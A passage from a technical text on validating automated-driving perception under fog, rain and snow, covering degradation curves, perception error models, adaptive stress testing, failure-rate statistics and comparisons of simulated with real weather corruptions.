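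To measure the remaining variation, the tester repeats some scenes without changing anything. A few repeats are not enough, because a scene that fails in one run out of ten has a 59 percent chance of passing five runs in a row. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If results vary, the tester should compare the share of failed runs in fog and in clear air for each scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite work in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, so a test with a borderline result is worth repeating in a second simulator.

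### The degradation curve

Next, the tester increases the fog in steps and records, for every scene, the distance from which the pedestrian stays on the object list. Plotting performance against severity gives the degradation curve. The following figures for the town car are invented.

| Visibility | Median distance | Distance reached in 95% of scenes | Scenes that miss the 30 m mark |
|---|---|---|---|
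| clear air | 80 m | 52 m | 0.1% |
| 165 m | 62 m | 40 m | 1% |
| 100 m | 48 m | 30 m | 5% |
| 50 m | 32 m | 19 m | 40% |

The median never falls below the required 30 m, even in fog where the car fails in 40 percent of scenes. The 95 percent curve crosses the pass mark at a visibility of 100 m. If the manufacturer accepts a failure in only one scene out of 100, the limit moves to 165 m. The tester therefore has to choose the acceptable share of failures before seeing the curve. The tester then has to add runs around the crossing, because the curve may bend between two widely spaced points.

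*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) describes a sweep of this kind with simulated lidar fog in CARLA. As visibility fell, the point cloud shrank to a small circle around the car, and the detector both missed objects and reported ones that weren't there. Recall doesn't count these false detections, so the tester should plot them as well.

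The sweep should continue to total degradation, with black images and empty point clouds. If the system still reports the pedestrian at that point, undegraded data must be reaching it by some other route. Performance that improves as the fog thickens also needs an explanation, as the recovery of the lidar points in Cerema's heaviest rain did.

The single sweeps also give a prediction for combined conditions. Suppose fog reduces the median distance to 80 percent of its clear-air value and darkness reduces it to 70 percent. If the two act independently, together they should reduce it to about 56 percent, or 45 m. If the measured median is only 25 m, they reinforce each other, and the combination needs its own sweep.

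### What average precision hides

The curve uses the distance at which the system first detects a single pedestrian. Most published tests instead report average precision, which can stay almost constant while this distance shrinks. Suppose fog delays the detection of the one pedestrian in the car's path from 35 m to 20 m, and the car, travelling at 50 km/h, can't stop in time and hits the pedestrian. The car covers the lost 15 m in 1.1 seconds, or about 22 lidar sweeps, so the system misses about 22 pedestrian boxes. In a test set of 10,000 such boxes, that lowers recall by only 0.2 percentage points.

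Average precision also depends only on the order of the confidence values. A detector might find two pedestrians in clear air, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and no phantoms. If fog lowers these values to 0.45 and 0.3, the average precision is still 1, but a car that ignores every box below 0.5 will miss both pedestrians.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured this effect on real photographs with a version of the YOLOv8 detector. The target was to miss at most 20 percent of objects, but with a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back to 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for any car to drive with. A degradation test should therefore use the threshold the car uses on the road and keep it fixed throughout the sweep. If the car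 adapts its threshold to the weather, that adaptation is part of the system under test.

For each pedestrian in the car's path, the tester should record the first detection, the distance from which detection is continuous, and the longest gap. Average precision is still useful for noticing changes between two versions of the software.

### When the car has to react

Once the car would have braked, an open-loop test can be wrong in either direction.

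The prediction from a recording can be too pessimistic. Suppose the pedestrian appears on the list at 45 m, stays there for one second and vanishes until the car is 25 m away. At 50 km/h the town car needs 26.2 m to stop, so the predicted outcome is a collision. In a closed loop, the car reacts during the first half-second and brakes at 5 m/s² during the next half-second, which slows it to 11.4 m/s (41 km/h). If it holds that speed until the pedestrian reappears, it needs less than 19 m to stop and does so with 6 m to spare.

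*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the opposite case. The simulated perception system detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame, so recall was perfect, but it sometimes failed to recognise the pedestrian as the same person it had detected before. As the probability of this error approached one half, the driving software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the car and the pedestrian would cross paths, and it did not brake.

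Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they compared a camera, a lidar and a combination of sensors in 500 simulated runs each. All three setups detected a jaywalking pedestrian at similar rates. With the lidar or the combination, the car always kept more than 1 m away. With the camera alone, it came within 1 m in 99.2 percent of runs, because errors in the pedestrian's estimated position kept the car from recognising the danger.

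A weakness of closed-loop testing is that errors in the simulated images affect how the car drives. *RECAST* (2026) reports an experiment with one driving planner and two methods of rendering the other vehicles. The planner avoided collisions in 22.2 percent of runs with the first method and 63.0 percent with the second. The paired difference of 41 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 56, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second method is the researchers' own, and its higher score doesn't show that it is more realistic. But with a difference this large, at least one of the simulations must misrepresent how well the planner avoids collisions. After a closed-loop failure, the tester should check the object list and the images before attributing the failure to the car.

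### Error models in place of sensors

Closed-loop runs with rendered images are slow. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) reports that rendering and image processing make a simulation take about ten times as much computation. A perception error model avoids both by changing the true object list directly.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted theirs to real recordings in the following steps:

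1. They replayed the 1,000 annotated scenes of nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and recorded its object lists.
2. They matched each true object to a reported one no more than 10 m away. Any true object without a match counted as missed.
3. They divided the area around the car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 m deep, and each of these cells into four levels of occlusion (how much of an object is hidden behind others).
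4. For every cell and level, they estimated seven numbers. Two are the probabilities that a detected object stays detected and that a missed one reappears. The other five describe the average error in distance and direction, its spread, and the correlation between the two.
5. Some cells contained little data, so they pulled the estimates towards those of neighbouring cells.

At each time step in the simulator, the model determines whether each object is on the list and then adds a random error to the object's position.

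The two probabilities in step 4 form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They determine how long a gap lasts. Consider two detectors that each find the pedestrian in 90 percent of sweeps at 20 Hz. The first one's misses are independent, so the probability of missing ten sweeps in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The second has only a 5 percent chance of recovering the pedestrian in each sweep after a miss. Its gaps last one second on average, and the probability that a given half-second contains no detection is

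0.1 × 0.95⁹ = 0.063,

or 6 percent. Fog, mud and glare last for many frames, so the second detector is a better model of a degraded one.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* tested how much the length of detection gaps matters when a car follows another vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions until the rate reached about 75 percent, and further increases made no difference. Gap length had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

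More elaborate models use more than the previous state. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes recurrent neural networks that learn from recordings from European highways how errors develop over longer periods.

An error model can reproduce only the kinds of error built into it. Piazzoni and colleagues' model produces no phantoms, so it cannot cause phantom braking. It also has no setting for weather, which they leave to future work. For the town car, the tester would have to fit a separate model at each visibility, using data from real or simulated fog. The nuScenes annotations are also half a second apart, so a tester using data of this kind can't tell one missed sweep from a gap of almost a second.

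Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but, they concede, probably less effective. For a fog test, the comparison should include the distribution of gap lengths.

### Searching for the worst cases

A sweep covers only the values the tester chose, and the worst case may lie between them. Search methods look for it automatically, but they need a way to recognise a failure. Metamorphic testing can do this without labels, by checking that the output stays the same, as it should, when only the weather changes. *DeepRoad* (2018), an early example, counts an image as inconsistent if changing the weather shifts the predicted steering angle by more than a set tolerance.

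The rule should require the same object list in both versions but not the same speed, because a good car slows down in fog. It also needs a limit on visibility, because the object list can't stay the same in arbitrarily dense fog. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) identifies the difficulty of formulating such rules as a major limitation of the method. Comparing the two versions also doesn't reveal a pedestrian whom the system misses in both.

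Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the method to predict when a steering network would crash a simulated car. A generative model added snow to the camera images, and a large change in the network's output counted as an alarm. The method predicted 141 of 196 crashes and raised 72 false alarms in 480 normal cases.

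Two thirds of the alarms were therefore correct, compared with at most 37 percent for the older methods. But the older methods were tested on more normal cases, between about 2,800 and 4,300. Zhang and colleagues' method gave a false alarm in 15 percent of normal cases, so with 3,000 of them it would produce 450 false alarms, and only 24 percent of its alarms would be correct. It finds more crashes than the older methods, but its higher precision comes from the smaller number of normal cases in its test.

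Violations can also come from the image generator. In *AutoMT* (2025), people rated the realism of 118 altered driving scenes. They considered most of them realistic, but found that one scene with an added roadside light looked blurry and unnaturally smooth.

*Bayesian optimisation* suits cases where each run takes a lot of time or computing power and a few continuous settings describe the scene, for example visibility, the height of the sun and the brightness of the pedestrian's coat. It needs a graded result, such as the number of metres by which the car beats the 30 m mark. A statistical model uses the runs so far to predict this margin for every untried combination, and the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then tries a combination for which a low margin is plausible. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 4 ± 1 m for one combination and 9 ± 5 m for another. Subtracting twice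 the uncertainty gives 2 m and −1 m, so the program tries the second, although its predicted margin is larger. It updates the model with the result and repeats the process. The method becomes less efficient as the number of settings grows, so it isn't suitable for choosing a separate disturbance for every sweep of a drive.

*Adaptive stress testing* is designed for such sequences. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to a lidar system that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. Their program adds simulated rain to each sweep of a recorded drive in turn and learns which sequences lead to a failure. It receives a large penalty if a drive ends without a failure and a smaller one for each improbable disturbance, so it looks for the most probable sequence that makes the system fail. The system fails if it loses a vehicle or places it more than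 2 m from its true position. Vehicles that the system also lost without rain don't count.

The search found a failure in 51.2 percent of 123 clear-weather nuScenes scenes with simulated rain of 20 to 40 mm/h. A random search with the same number of attempts found one in 25.1 percent. With rain of 5 to 15 mm/h, the figures were 31.7 and 22.1 percent, so the search had a smaller advantage in lighter rain, which is closer to the town car's domain.

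In a simpler experiment, the program could remove only the lidar points on a single turning vehicle. It found that removing 15 points in one sweep was enough to turn the vehicle's detected heading by almost 180 degrees. The system then predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. This result gives engineers a specific weakness to fix, which testing at a range of rain rates would probably not have revealed.

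### Why a failure found by search is not a failure rate

The 51.2 percent is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one failure, and it tried up to 2,000 sequences in each. Suppose a system fails in only one out of every 1,000 random versions of the rain. Even a random search with 2,000 attempts will then find a failure with probability

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86.

The search would find a failure in 86 percent of scenes, although the failure rate in that rain would be 0.1 percent. A longer search would raise the percentage of scenes with a failure without changing the failure rate.

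*Importance sampling* can turn such a search into an estimate of the failure rate. The program produces dangerous runs more often than they really occur, then weights each one by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. If half of the test runs have fog with 50 m visibility, but only 0.2 percent of real encounters do, each failure in that fog counts as 0.002/0.5 = 0.004 of a failure.

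Innes and Ramamoorthy used this technique for a car that must brake when the vehicle ahead stops. They fitted an error model to a camera detector and ran 10,000 ordinary simulations without a crash. Their adaptive method made the detector miss more often at the distances where a miss was dangerous, and 52 of 100 runs then crashed. After weighting, the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder method, which gave the detector a 50 percent chance of detecting the vehicle at every distance, produced 77 crashes in 100 runs but an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The number of crashes in a search is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the estimate.

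Even the better estimate is probably far too low for a real car. The error model calculates the probability of detecting the other vehicle from its type, position, angle and occlusion, then draws the result for each frame separately. A crash therefore requires a long series of independently drawn missed detections. On the road, one patch of mud or low sun can cause all the misses together. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather and time of day.

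### How many scenes are enough

For an ordinary failure rate, the tester draws scenes at random and counts the failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95 percent confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For 300 scenes,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994,

or about 1 percent. A convenient approximation is 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the town car has to pass about 3,000 scenes without a failure. If it fails once in 300 scenes, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and it takes about 474 scenes with one failure to get back to 1 percent. The tester must also fix the number of scenes beforehand, because stopping at a convenient moment makes the limit too low.

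The formula requires independent scenes, and neighbouring frames are far from independent. A 20 Hz lidar delivers 300 sweeps in 15 seconds, but they all show the same pedestrian in the same fog. If the detector finds the pedestrian in one sweep, it will probably do so in the next. For m frames per scene with a correlation of r between them, N frames are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent ones. With 300 scenes of 40 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 12,000 frames are worth about 330. A tester who counted them all as independent would claim an upper limit of 0.025 percent when the data support about 1 percent.

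Scenes can also be related to one another. Three hundred versions of one crossing with different random droplets are evidence only about that crossing, and repeated runs of an unreliable simulator don't add scenes either. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather persists for minutes, so images from one drive are not random draws from all weather. The tester should therefore select streets, pedestrians and times of day separately, and calculate the uncertainty from whole scenes or drives.

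### Weighting by exposure

If a benchmark gives every severity the same number of runs, its average failure rate won't match the rate on any real road. Each condition's failure rate needs to be weighted by its exposure, the share of the car's encounters with pedestrians that happen in that condition. The following table combines the failure rates from the degradation curve with invented exposures.

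| Visibility | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| 165 m | 1.2% | 1% | 0.012% |
| 100 m | 0.6% | 5% | 0.030% |
| 50 m | 0.2% | 40% | 0.080% |
| all | 100% | | 0.220% |

The overall rate is 0.22 percent, and fog causes 55 percent of the failures, although it occurs in only 2 percent of encounters. The plain average of the four failure rates is 11.5 percent, which would overstate the overall rate by a factor of about 50. The result is sensitive to the weather data. If fog with 50 m visibility is twice as common as in the table, the overall rate rises to 0.30 percent.

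Most of the statistical uncertainty, however, comes from clear air. With 1,000 scenes in each condition, the contribution of the densest fog has a standard error of only 0.003 percentage points, because the error is multiplied by that condition's small exposure. The standard error for clear air is 0.1 points, as large as the contribution itself. The tester therefore needs relatively few foggy scenes to find out that dense fog is a problem, but many thousands of clear ones to determine the overall rate.

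### Testing the warning

The failure rates in the table assume that the car keeps driving at 50 km/h. If it always recognised fog with 50 m visibility and slowed to a safe speed in time, the overall rate would fall from 0.22 to 0.14 percent. If it failed to do so in a quarter of cases, the rate would be 0.16 percent. A test of degradation detection therefore measures when the warning comes, how often it fails to come, and how often it is false.

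The tester first has to define when a warning is due, preferably using the degradation curve. A warning is then due when the recognition distance falls below the stopping distance, which is 26 m on the wet road at 50 km/h. Fog density alone is a poor criterion, because a car that still recognises pedestrians at 60 m does not need to slow down.

*Warning time* is the interval between the warning and the drop in recognition distance. In the fog bank described earlier, the town car has to slow from 50 to 36 km/h, which takes 1.9 seconds of gentle braking at 2 m/s². With half a second to react, the warning has to come at least 2.4 seconds before the recognition distance drops.

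A *missed warning* is one that comes too late or not at all. If 170 of 200 fog-bank runs produce a warning in time, 18 a late one and 12 none, the missed-warning rate is 15 percent. Counting the late warnings as successes would reduce the rate to 6 percent and hide the fault that NHTSA describes in some of the Tesla crashes. The tests should include sudden and gradual fog, a single dirty sensor, and an empty street. An empty street has no objects, so the system can't use their disappearance to detect that its view is getting worse.

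*Needless warnings* are those given when perception is still good enough. The clear versions of the foggy runs show how often they occur, but the tester should add conditions that look bad but do no harm, such as a white wall or dirt that covers only sky. Even a low rate can be a nuisance. One needless warning in 100 clear scenes of 20 seconds each amounts to one every 33 minutes of driving. A human driver would soon start to ignore the warnings, and the town car would keep slowing down unnecessarily.

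The rates of missed and needless warnings depend on the alarm threshold, so the tester should report both at the same setting. The share of warnings that are justified also depends on the proportion of dangerous situations in the test. Zhang and colleagues' snow method recognised 72 percent of crashes and gave a false alarm in 15 percent of normal cases. If one situation in 1,000 were dangerous, it would give about 150 needless warnings and 0.7 correct ones per 1,000 situations, so only about one warning in 200 would be justified.

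Their results also show that the method with the most correct warnings may not warn earliest. The snow method recognised the most crashes, 141, but many of its alarms came shortly before the impact. A variant that narrowed the lane in the image recognised 135, and its alarms tended to come earlier. The variant might well be the better choice for a car that needs 2.4 seconds to slow down, but settling this would require counting how many crashes each method warned of at least 2.4 seconds ahead.

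## Comparing simulated with real degradation

All the failure rates in the previous section come from simulated fog. Real fog may make the town car fail more often, less often, or equally often but in different scenes. A tester can check this by comparing the sensor signals, the detector's scores, or the pass/fail results between simulated and real fog.

### Signals, scores and verdicts

For the town car, the tester could place a pedestrian dummy at known distances on a quiet street and record it on a clear day, then record it again in fog while measuring the visibility with a transmissometer. Software would then add fog of the same visibility to the clear recording. The tester could compare the real and simulated fog recordings at three levels.

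- *Signals.* Does the dummy's coat keep the same contrast in both images, and does the lidar receive the same number of points from it?
- *Scores.* Does the detector reach the same recall, or recognise the dummy from the same distance?
- *Verdicts.* Do the same scenes pass and fail the 30 m mark?

A perception system can score differently on simulated and real degradation even when the measured properties of the images match, because nobody measures every property of an image. For example, simulated fog can have the right contrast but outlines that are too sharp. A detector that depends on outlines will do better in the simulated fog than in real fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images can look alike and still produce different internal representations in a network.

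Simulated and real tests can give the same score but different pass/fail results. Suppose the detector recognises the pedestrian at 40 m in all ten simulated scenes, but in real fog it does so at 52 m in five scenes and 28 m in the other five. The average is 40 m in both cases. If the car needs more than 28 m but less than 40 m to stop, it fails in half of the real scenes and in none of the simulated ones. A slight timing error can also reverse the result when the car has barely enough room to brake, while a large improvement in image quality may not change it.

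Simulated and real tests can give the same verdict for different reasons. A car may fail in simulation because the computed fog is too thick, and fail on the street because its lens is wet. If the manufacturer then installs software that handles only one of these problems, the verdicts will no longer match. Signals and scores are therefore worth recording even when the verdicts agree.

### A hundred paired scenes

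Suppose the tester produces 100 such pairs, with these invented results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 70 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 10 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 80 scenes. But the car failed in 18 real scenes, and the simulation missed 8 of those failures (44 percent), giving false confidence in those scenes. Of the 22 simulated failures, 12 were false alarms, so engineers would spend much of their time on problems that don't exist.

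Agreement of 80 percent overstates how well the simulation predicts real failures. A program that simulated nothing and passed every scene would agree with reality in 82 of the 100 scenes. Easy scenes also inflate the figure. If the tester adds 900 clear-air pairs that pass in both simulation and reality, agreement rises to 98 percent, but the simulation still misses 8 of the 18 real failures.

Comparing the overall failure rates is no better, because the false alarms roughly cancel out the missed failures. The rates are 22 percent in simulation and 18 percent in reality, and by the formula for paired runs in the previous section, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 4.5 points. A tester who looked only at these rates would conclude that the simulation was about right.

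The useful figures are the share of real failures that the simulation misses (8 of 18) and the share of real passes that it marks as failures (12 of 82, or 15 percent). Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that publish the full table from paired runs and rates like these, and that separate routine scenes from those close to the pass mark.

With eighteen failures, the 95 percent interval for the missed share runs from about 25 to 66 percent, and the tester can narrow it only by collecting more real failures. If the car failed in 1 percent of real scenes, 100 random pairs would contain about one failure. The tester therefore has to choose difficult scenes for the comparison, and can't use the same table to estimate how often the car fails on ordinary roads.

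Some disagreement between simulated and real results comes from variation in the real runs. Two real runs of the same scene differ when the fog drifts or the car starts half a second late. If repeating the real runs gives the same verdict in only 90 of 100 scenes, even a perfect simulation would match the real verdict in about 90. The tester should measure how often real runs agree before attributing disagreement to the simulator, and check that the same program is used to determine pass and fail in both settings.

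The tester can also set a stricter mark in simulation, for example 35 m instead of 30 m, to reduce missed failures while accepting more false alarms. Suppose this turns five of the eight missed failures and nine of the 70 shared passes into simulated failures. The simulation now misses 3 of 18 real failures, and false alarms rise from 12 to 21. This is probably an improvement for a car that might hit a pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider a stricter criterion appropriate where false confidence is the more serious error, as long as the tester also reports the additional false alarms.

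### Corrupted photographs and new photographs

In most published studies, researchers test many networks on simulated and real disturbances and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. If each network's two scores are plotted as a point, a correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reported an early large comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 networks, which name the main object in a photograph, under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one network scores 80 percent on ordinary test images and 75 percent on a changed set, while another scores 90 and 76. The second does better on the changed images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with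 5 for the first.

They therefore fitted a curve β to 78 standard networks. It gives the accuracy on the changed images that one would expect from a network's ordinary accuracy. If a₁ is the accuracy on ordinary images and a₂ the accuracy on changed ones, the *effective robustness* is

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁).

If the curve predicts 70 percent for the first network, its score of 75 percent gives an effective robustness of 5 points.

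Among the study's non-standard networks, such as those whose designers had tried to make them robust, effective robustness to computed corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same kinds of object. This correlation accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but networks trained on those two still gained little effective robustness on new datasets. Training on larger and more varied data helped most broadly, though it didn't always work.

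The natural changes in this study were new collections of photographs, neighbouring video frames, and pictures selected because an older network had misclassified them. The result is a good reason not to treat robustness to corruptions as robustness in general. But none of the changes involved weather, so it is weak evidence on whether simulated fog predicts real fog. The networks also date from 2020 or earlier.

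Tests with simulated disturbances can better predict robustness to real ones when the two are more closely matched. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) cites earlier work that found robustness to synthetic blur highly predictive of robustness to real blur. The paper also reports experiments on how the choice of corruptions affects the correlation between synthetic and natural robustness.

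The study began with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, which is how far training on one protects a network against the other. Suppose a network trained on neither corruption A nor B keeps 50 percent of its clean accuracy under B. Training on B raises this to 75 percent, and training on A instead raises it to 70 percent. Training on A therefore gives 20 of the 25 points gained by training on B, a ratio of 0.8. If the same calculation with A and B swapped gives 0.6, the overlap score is the average, 0.7.

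Grouping the corruptions by these scores gave six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, and colour distortions. Across 21 networks, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was only 0.10 when they came from different categories but 0.67 when they came from the same one, so testing on six kinds of blur adds little to testing on one.

Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of random benchmarks and compared them with five sets of natural images, including ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Benchmarks of six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.695 with ObjectNet. The average rose to 0.757 when the six corruptions came from all six categories, and to 0.789 with twelve corruptions from all six. The other four sets followed the same pattern, so a varied selection helps modestly.

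These correlations are much higher than 0.24, partly because the studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, without correcting it with a curve like β. They write that their networks have similar clean accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a set that ranges from the small ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on extra images. The networks' general quality may therefore account for part of the correlation.

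### Segmentation networks in real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) later studied a problem closer to the town car's in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested segmentation networks trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes. One set of test images was Cityscapes with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied, all at severity 3. The other was ACDC, a collection of street images taken in real fog, rain or snow, or at night.

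The table gives the correlation r between the networks' mean intersection over union on the two sets. The last column converts r into the chance that the synthetic test correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen networks scores higher in the real condition. Guessing would give 50 percent. The conversion, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
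|---|---|---|---|
| mean of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| snow | snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| frost | fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| fog | fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| brightness | night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, but not for every type of corruption. The two weakest rows may be weak because the fog in ImageNet-C ignores distance and the brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, not darker. These results therefore count against those two corruptions in particular. Fog computed with Koschmieder's law from a depth map might do better, but the study didn't include it.

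The strong result for snow is more surprising because, as Agnihotri and colleagues note, synthetic snow looks quite different from the snow in ACDC. A test can evidently rank networks well even when its simulated condition doesn't look like the real one.

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a network may find the two similar, because the frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the image. The difference may also be due to chance. They list 26 combinations of network design for Cityscapes. If those 26 networks were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog and from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost. These intervals overlap, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are closely related.

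The synthetic and real images also differ in location. The synthetic ones show Cityscapes streets with an added corruption, while the real ones, from ACDC, show other streets in bad weather. A network that handles unfamiliar streets poorly will score badly on ACDC whatever the weather. To isolate the effect of the weather, the researchers would need to photograph the same streets in clear weather and in fog, then add simulated fog to the clear images.

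### S2R-Bench

Comparing scores directly can show whether a simulation is too mild or too harsh, which correlations don't show. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded about 700 km of driving in and around Beijing in the winter of 2023 to 2024 with a camera, an 80-line lidar and two radars. The labelled data contain 10,117 frames. Some were recorded in clear conditions and some in real snow, fog, strong light and other disturbances. The rest are clear scenes with similar disturbances added by four published corruption suites.

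One detector was trained on clear lidar data and another on clear camera images, and both were then tested under real and simulated disturbances. The table gives their 3D detection scores for cars in percent, with a range where scores differ between suites.

| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–25.6 | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
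| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–22.7 | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Strong light | 31.1 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 |

The ranges exclude two scores, 33.2 for lidar and 38.8 for the camera. Each appears under quite different corruptions, identical to two decimal places, so both are presumably scores on data that a suite had left unchanged.

At face value, the simulated fog is too harsh for the lidar and far too mild for the camera. Even in the suite closest to reality, the camera detector scored nearly three times as high as it did in real fog. A manufacturer who relied on that simulation would trust the camera too much and might blame the lidar for failures that don't occur in real fog.

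However, the real and simulated frames show different streets, which probably explains a good part of the gap. If 33.2 is the lidar detector's clear-weather score, the detector did better in real fog than in clear air, and much better in snow. Snow doesn't improve lidar detection, so the snowy streets must have been easier, perhaps because the cars were closer. One of the radars did worse in real fog, scoring 9.0 compared with 28.6 in simulated fog, although fog hardly affects radar waves. Water on its cover or a more difficult street could be responsible. The table shows that simulated and real scores can differ by a factor of three, but not how much of this difference comes from the fog.

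When Wang and colleagues trained the camera detector on real bad weather instead of clear images, it scored 21.5 in real fog and between 18.9 and 20.0 in simulated fog. The simulated score was now 7 to 12 percent too low, whereas it had been about three times too high on the same test images before. Whether simulated fog is realistic enough therefore depends on the detector, so the manufacturer has to repeat the comparison after retraining.

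Wang and colleagues also report a perfect match for lidar and both radars in fog, using a detector trained on simulated data. The same six numbers appear elsewhere in the paper as the results of a detector trained on clear data, so the match is more likely to come from a copying error than from a perfect simulation.

Their criterion for a good simulation is a score within 30 percent of the real one. By this standard, a simulated score of 38 would be a good match for the lidar's real score of 54 in light snow. That may be close enough for choosing between corruption suites, but testing whether a car meets a pass mark requires a much closer match.

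### What a correlation can support

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores would not tell the manufacturer how often the town car fails. Take three invented networks with these scores in percent:

| Network | Clear air | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The correlation between the last two columns is exactly 1, so the simulation ranks the networks correctly. It predicts a loss of 10 points, but the real loss is 30. Someone who tested only network C in simulated fog would expect 70 percent in real fog and get 50. The results for A and B would reveal the error, but only because somebody had already tested those networks in real fog.

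The table also shows how general quality can produce a correlation. All three networks lose the same amount in fog, so none is more robust, and the correlation comes entirely from their scores in clear air. Scores on images tinted green would predict performance in real fog equally well if the tint lowered each network's score by 10 points.

A *partial correlation* removes this effect. If x and y are the simulated and real scores and z is the score in clear air, it is

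(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Agnihotri and colleagues don't make this correction for the clear-air score. If that score had a correlation of 0.85 with both the simulated and real degradation scores, their overall correlation of 0.759 would fall to 0.13. If those correlations were 0.5, it would fall only to 0.68, so the correction could remove most of the correlation or very little of it. The networks' general quality is unlikely to explain all of the correlation, because the same networks produced a correlation of only 0.349 for fog.

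Training can also distort the comparison. Laugros and colleagues devised their overlap scores because training a model on one corruption raises its score on similar ones. If the manufacturer trains the town car's detector on simulated fog and then tests it in fog from similar software, the score will rise whether or not the detector has improved in real fog.

Two results from earlier sections suggest how large this effect can be. In FogDrive, training on computed fog more than doubled a detector's score in the same fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found that training on computed fog raised the score on real foggy photographs by only about 3 points. The tasks and networks differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but a tester who had seen only results on computed fog would overestimate the gain in real fog.

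The rule against training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C still allows training on very similar ones. A stricter tester would keep a whole category of corruptions out of training, or use a fog model the developers have never seen, and would publish what the detector was trained on.

### The argument from cost

Defenders of synthetic tests can accept most of this. Agnihotri and colleagues claim only that the tests are reliable for comparing one network with another. They add that collecting varied real data takes much effort, whereas software can easily corrupt labelled images. Taori and colleagues, whose results are the least favourable to synthetic tests, also warn against using those results as a reason to abandon research on synthetic corruptions.

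This reply is convincing for development work. If the manufacturer has 20 versions of the detector, computed snow can help to eliminate the worst before winter. Choosing between two good versions is harder, because the 77 percent in the table applies to networks picked at random from a varied set, and two successive versions of one detector are usually much more alike. The ImageNet-C corruption for fog puts only 61 percent of pairs in the right order, so it is hardly worth running.

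Cheap simulated runs can also help to estimate the real failure rate, provided that the tester has some real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention Sim2Val, which combines paired measurements with *control variates*, a statistical method for correcting an estimate with the help of a related quantity. The table of 100 pairs shows the principle. Of the scenes that fail in simulation, 45 percent also fail in reality (10 of 22), and of those that pass, 10 percent do (8 of 78). Suppose the tester simulates 10,000 further scenes of the same kind and 25 percent fail. The estimate of the real failure rate is then

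0.25 × 45.5% + 0.75 × 10.3% = 19.1%,

instead of the 18 percent observed in the pairs.

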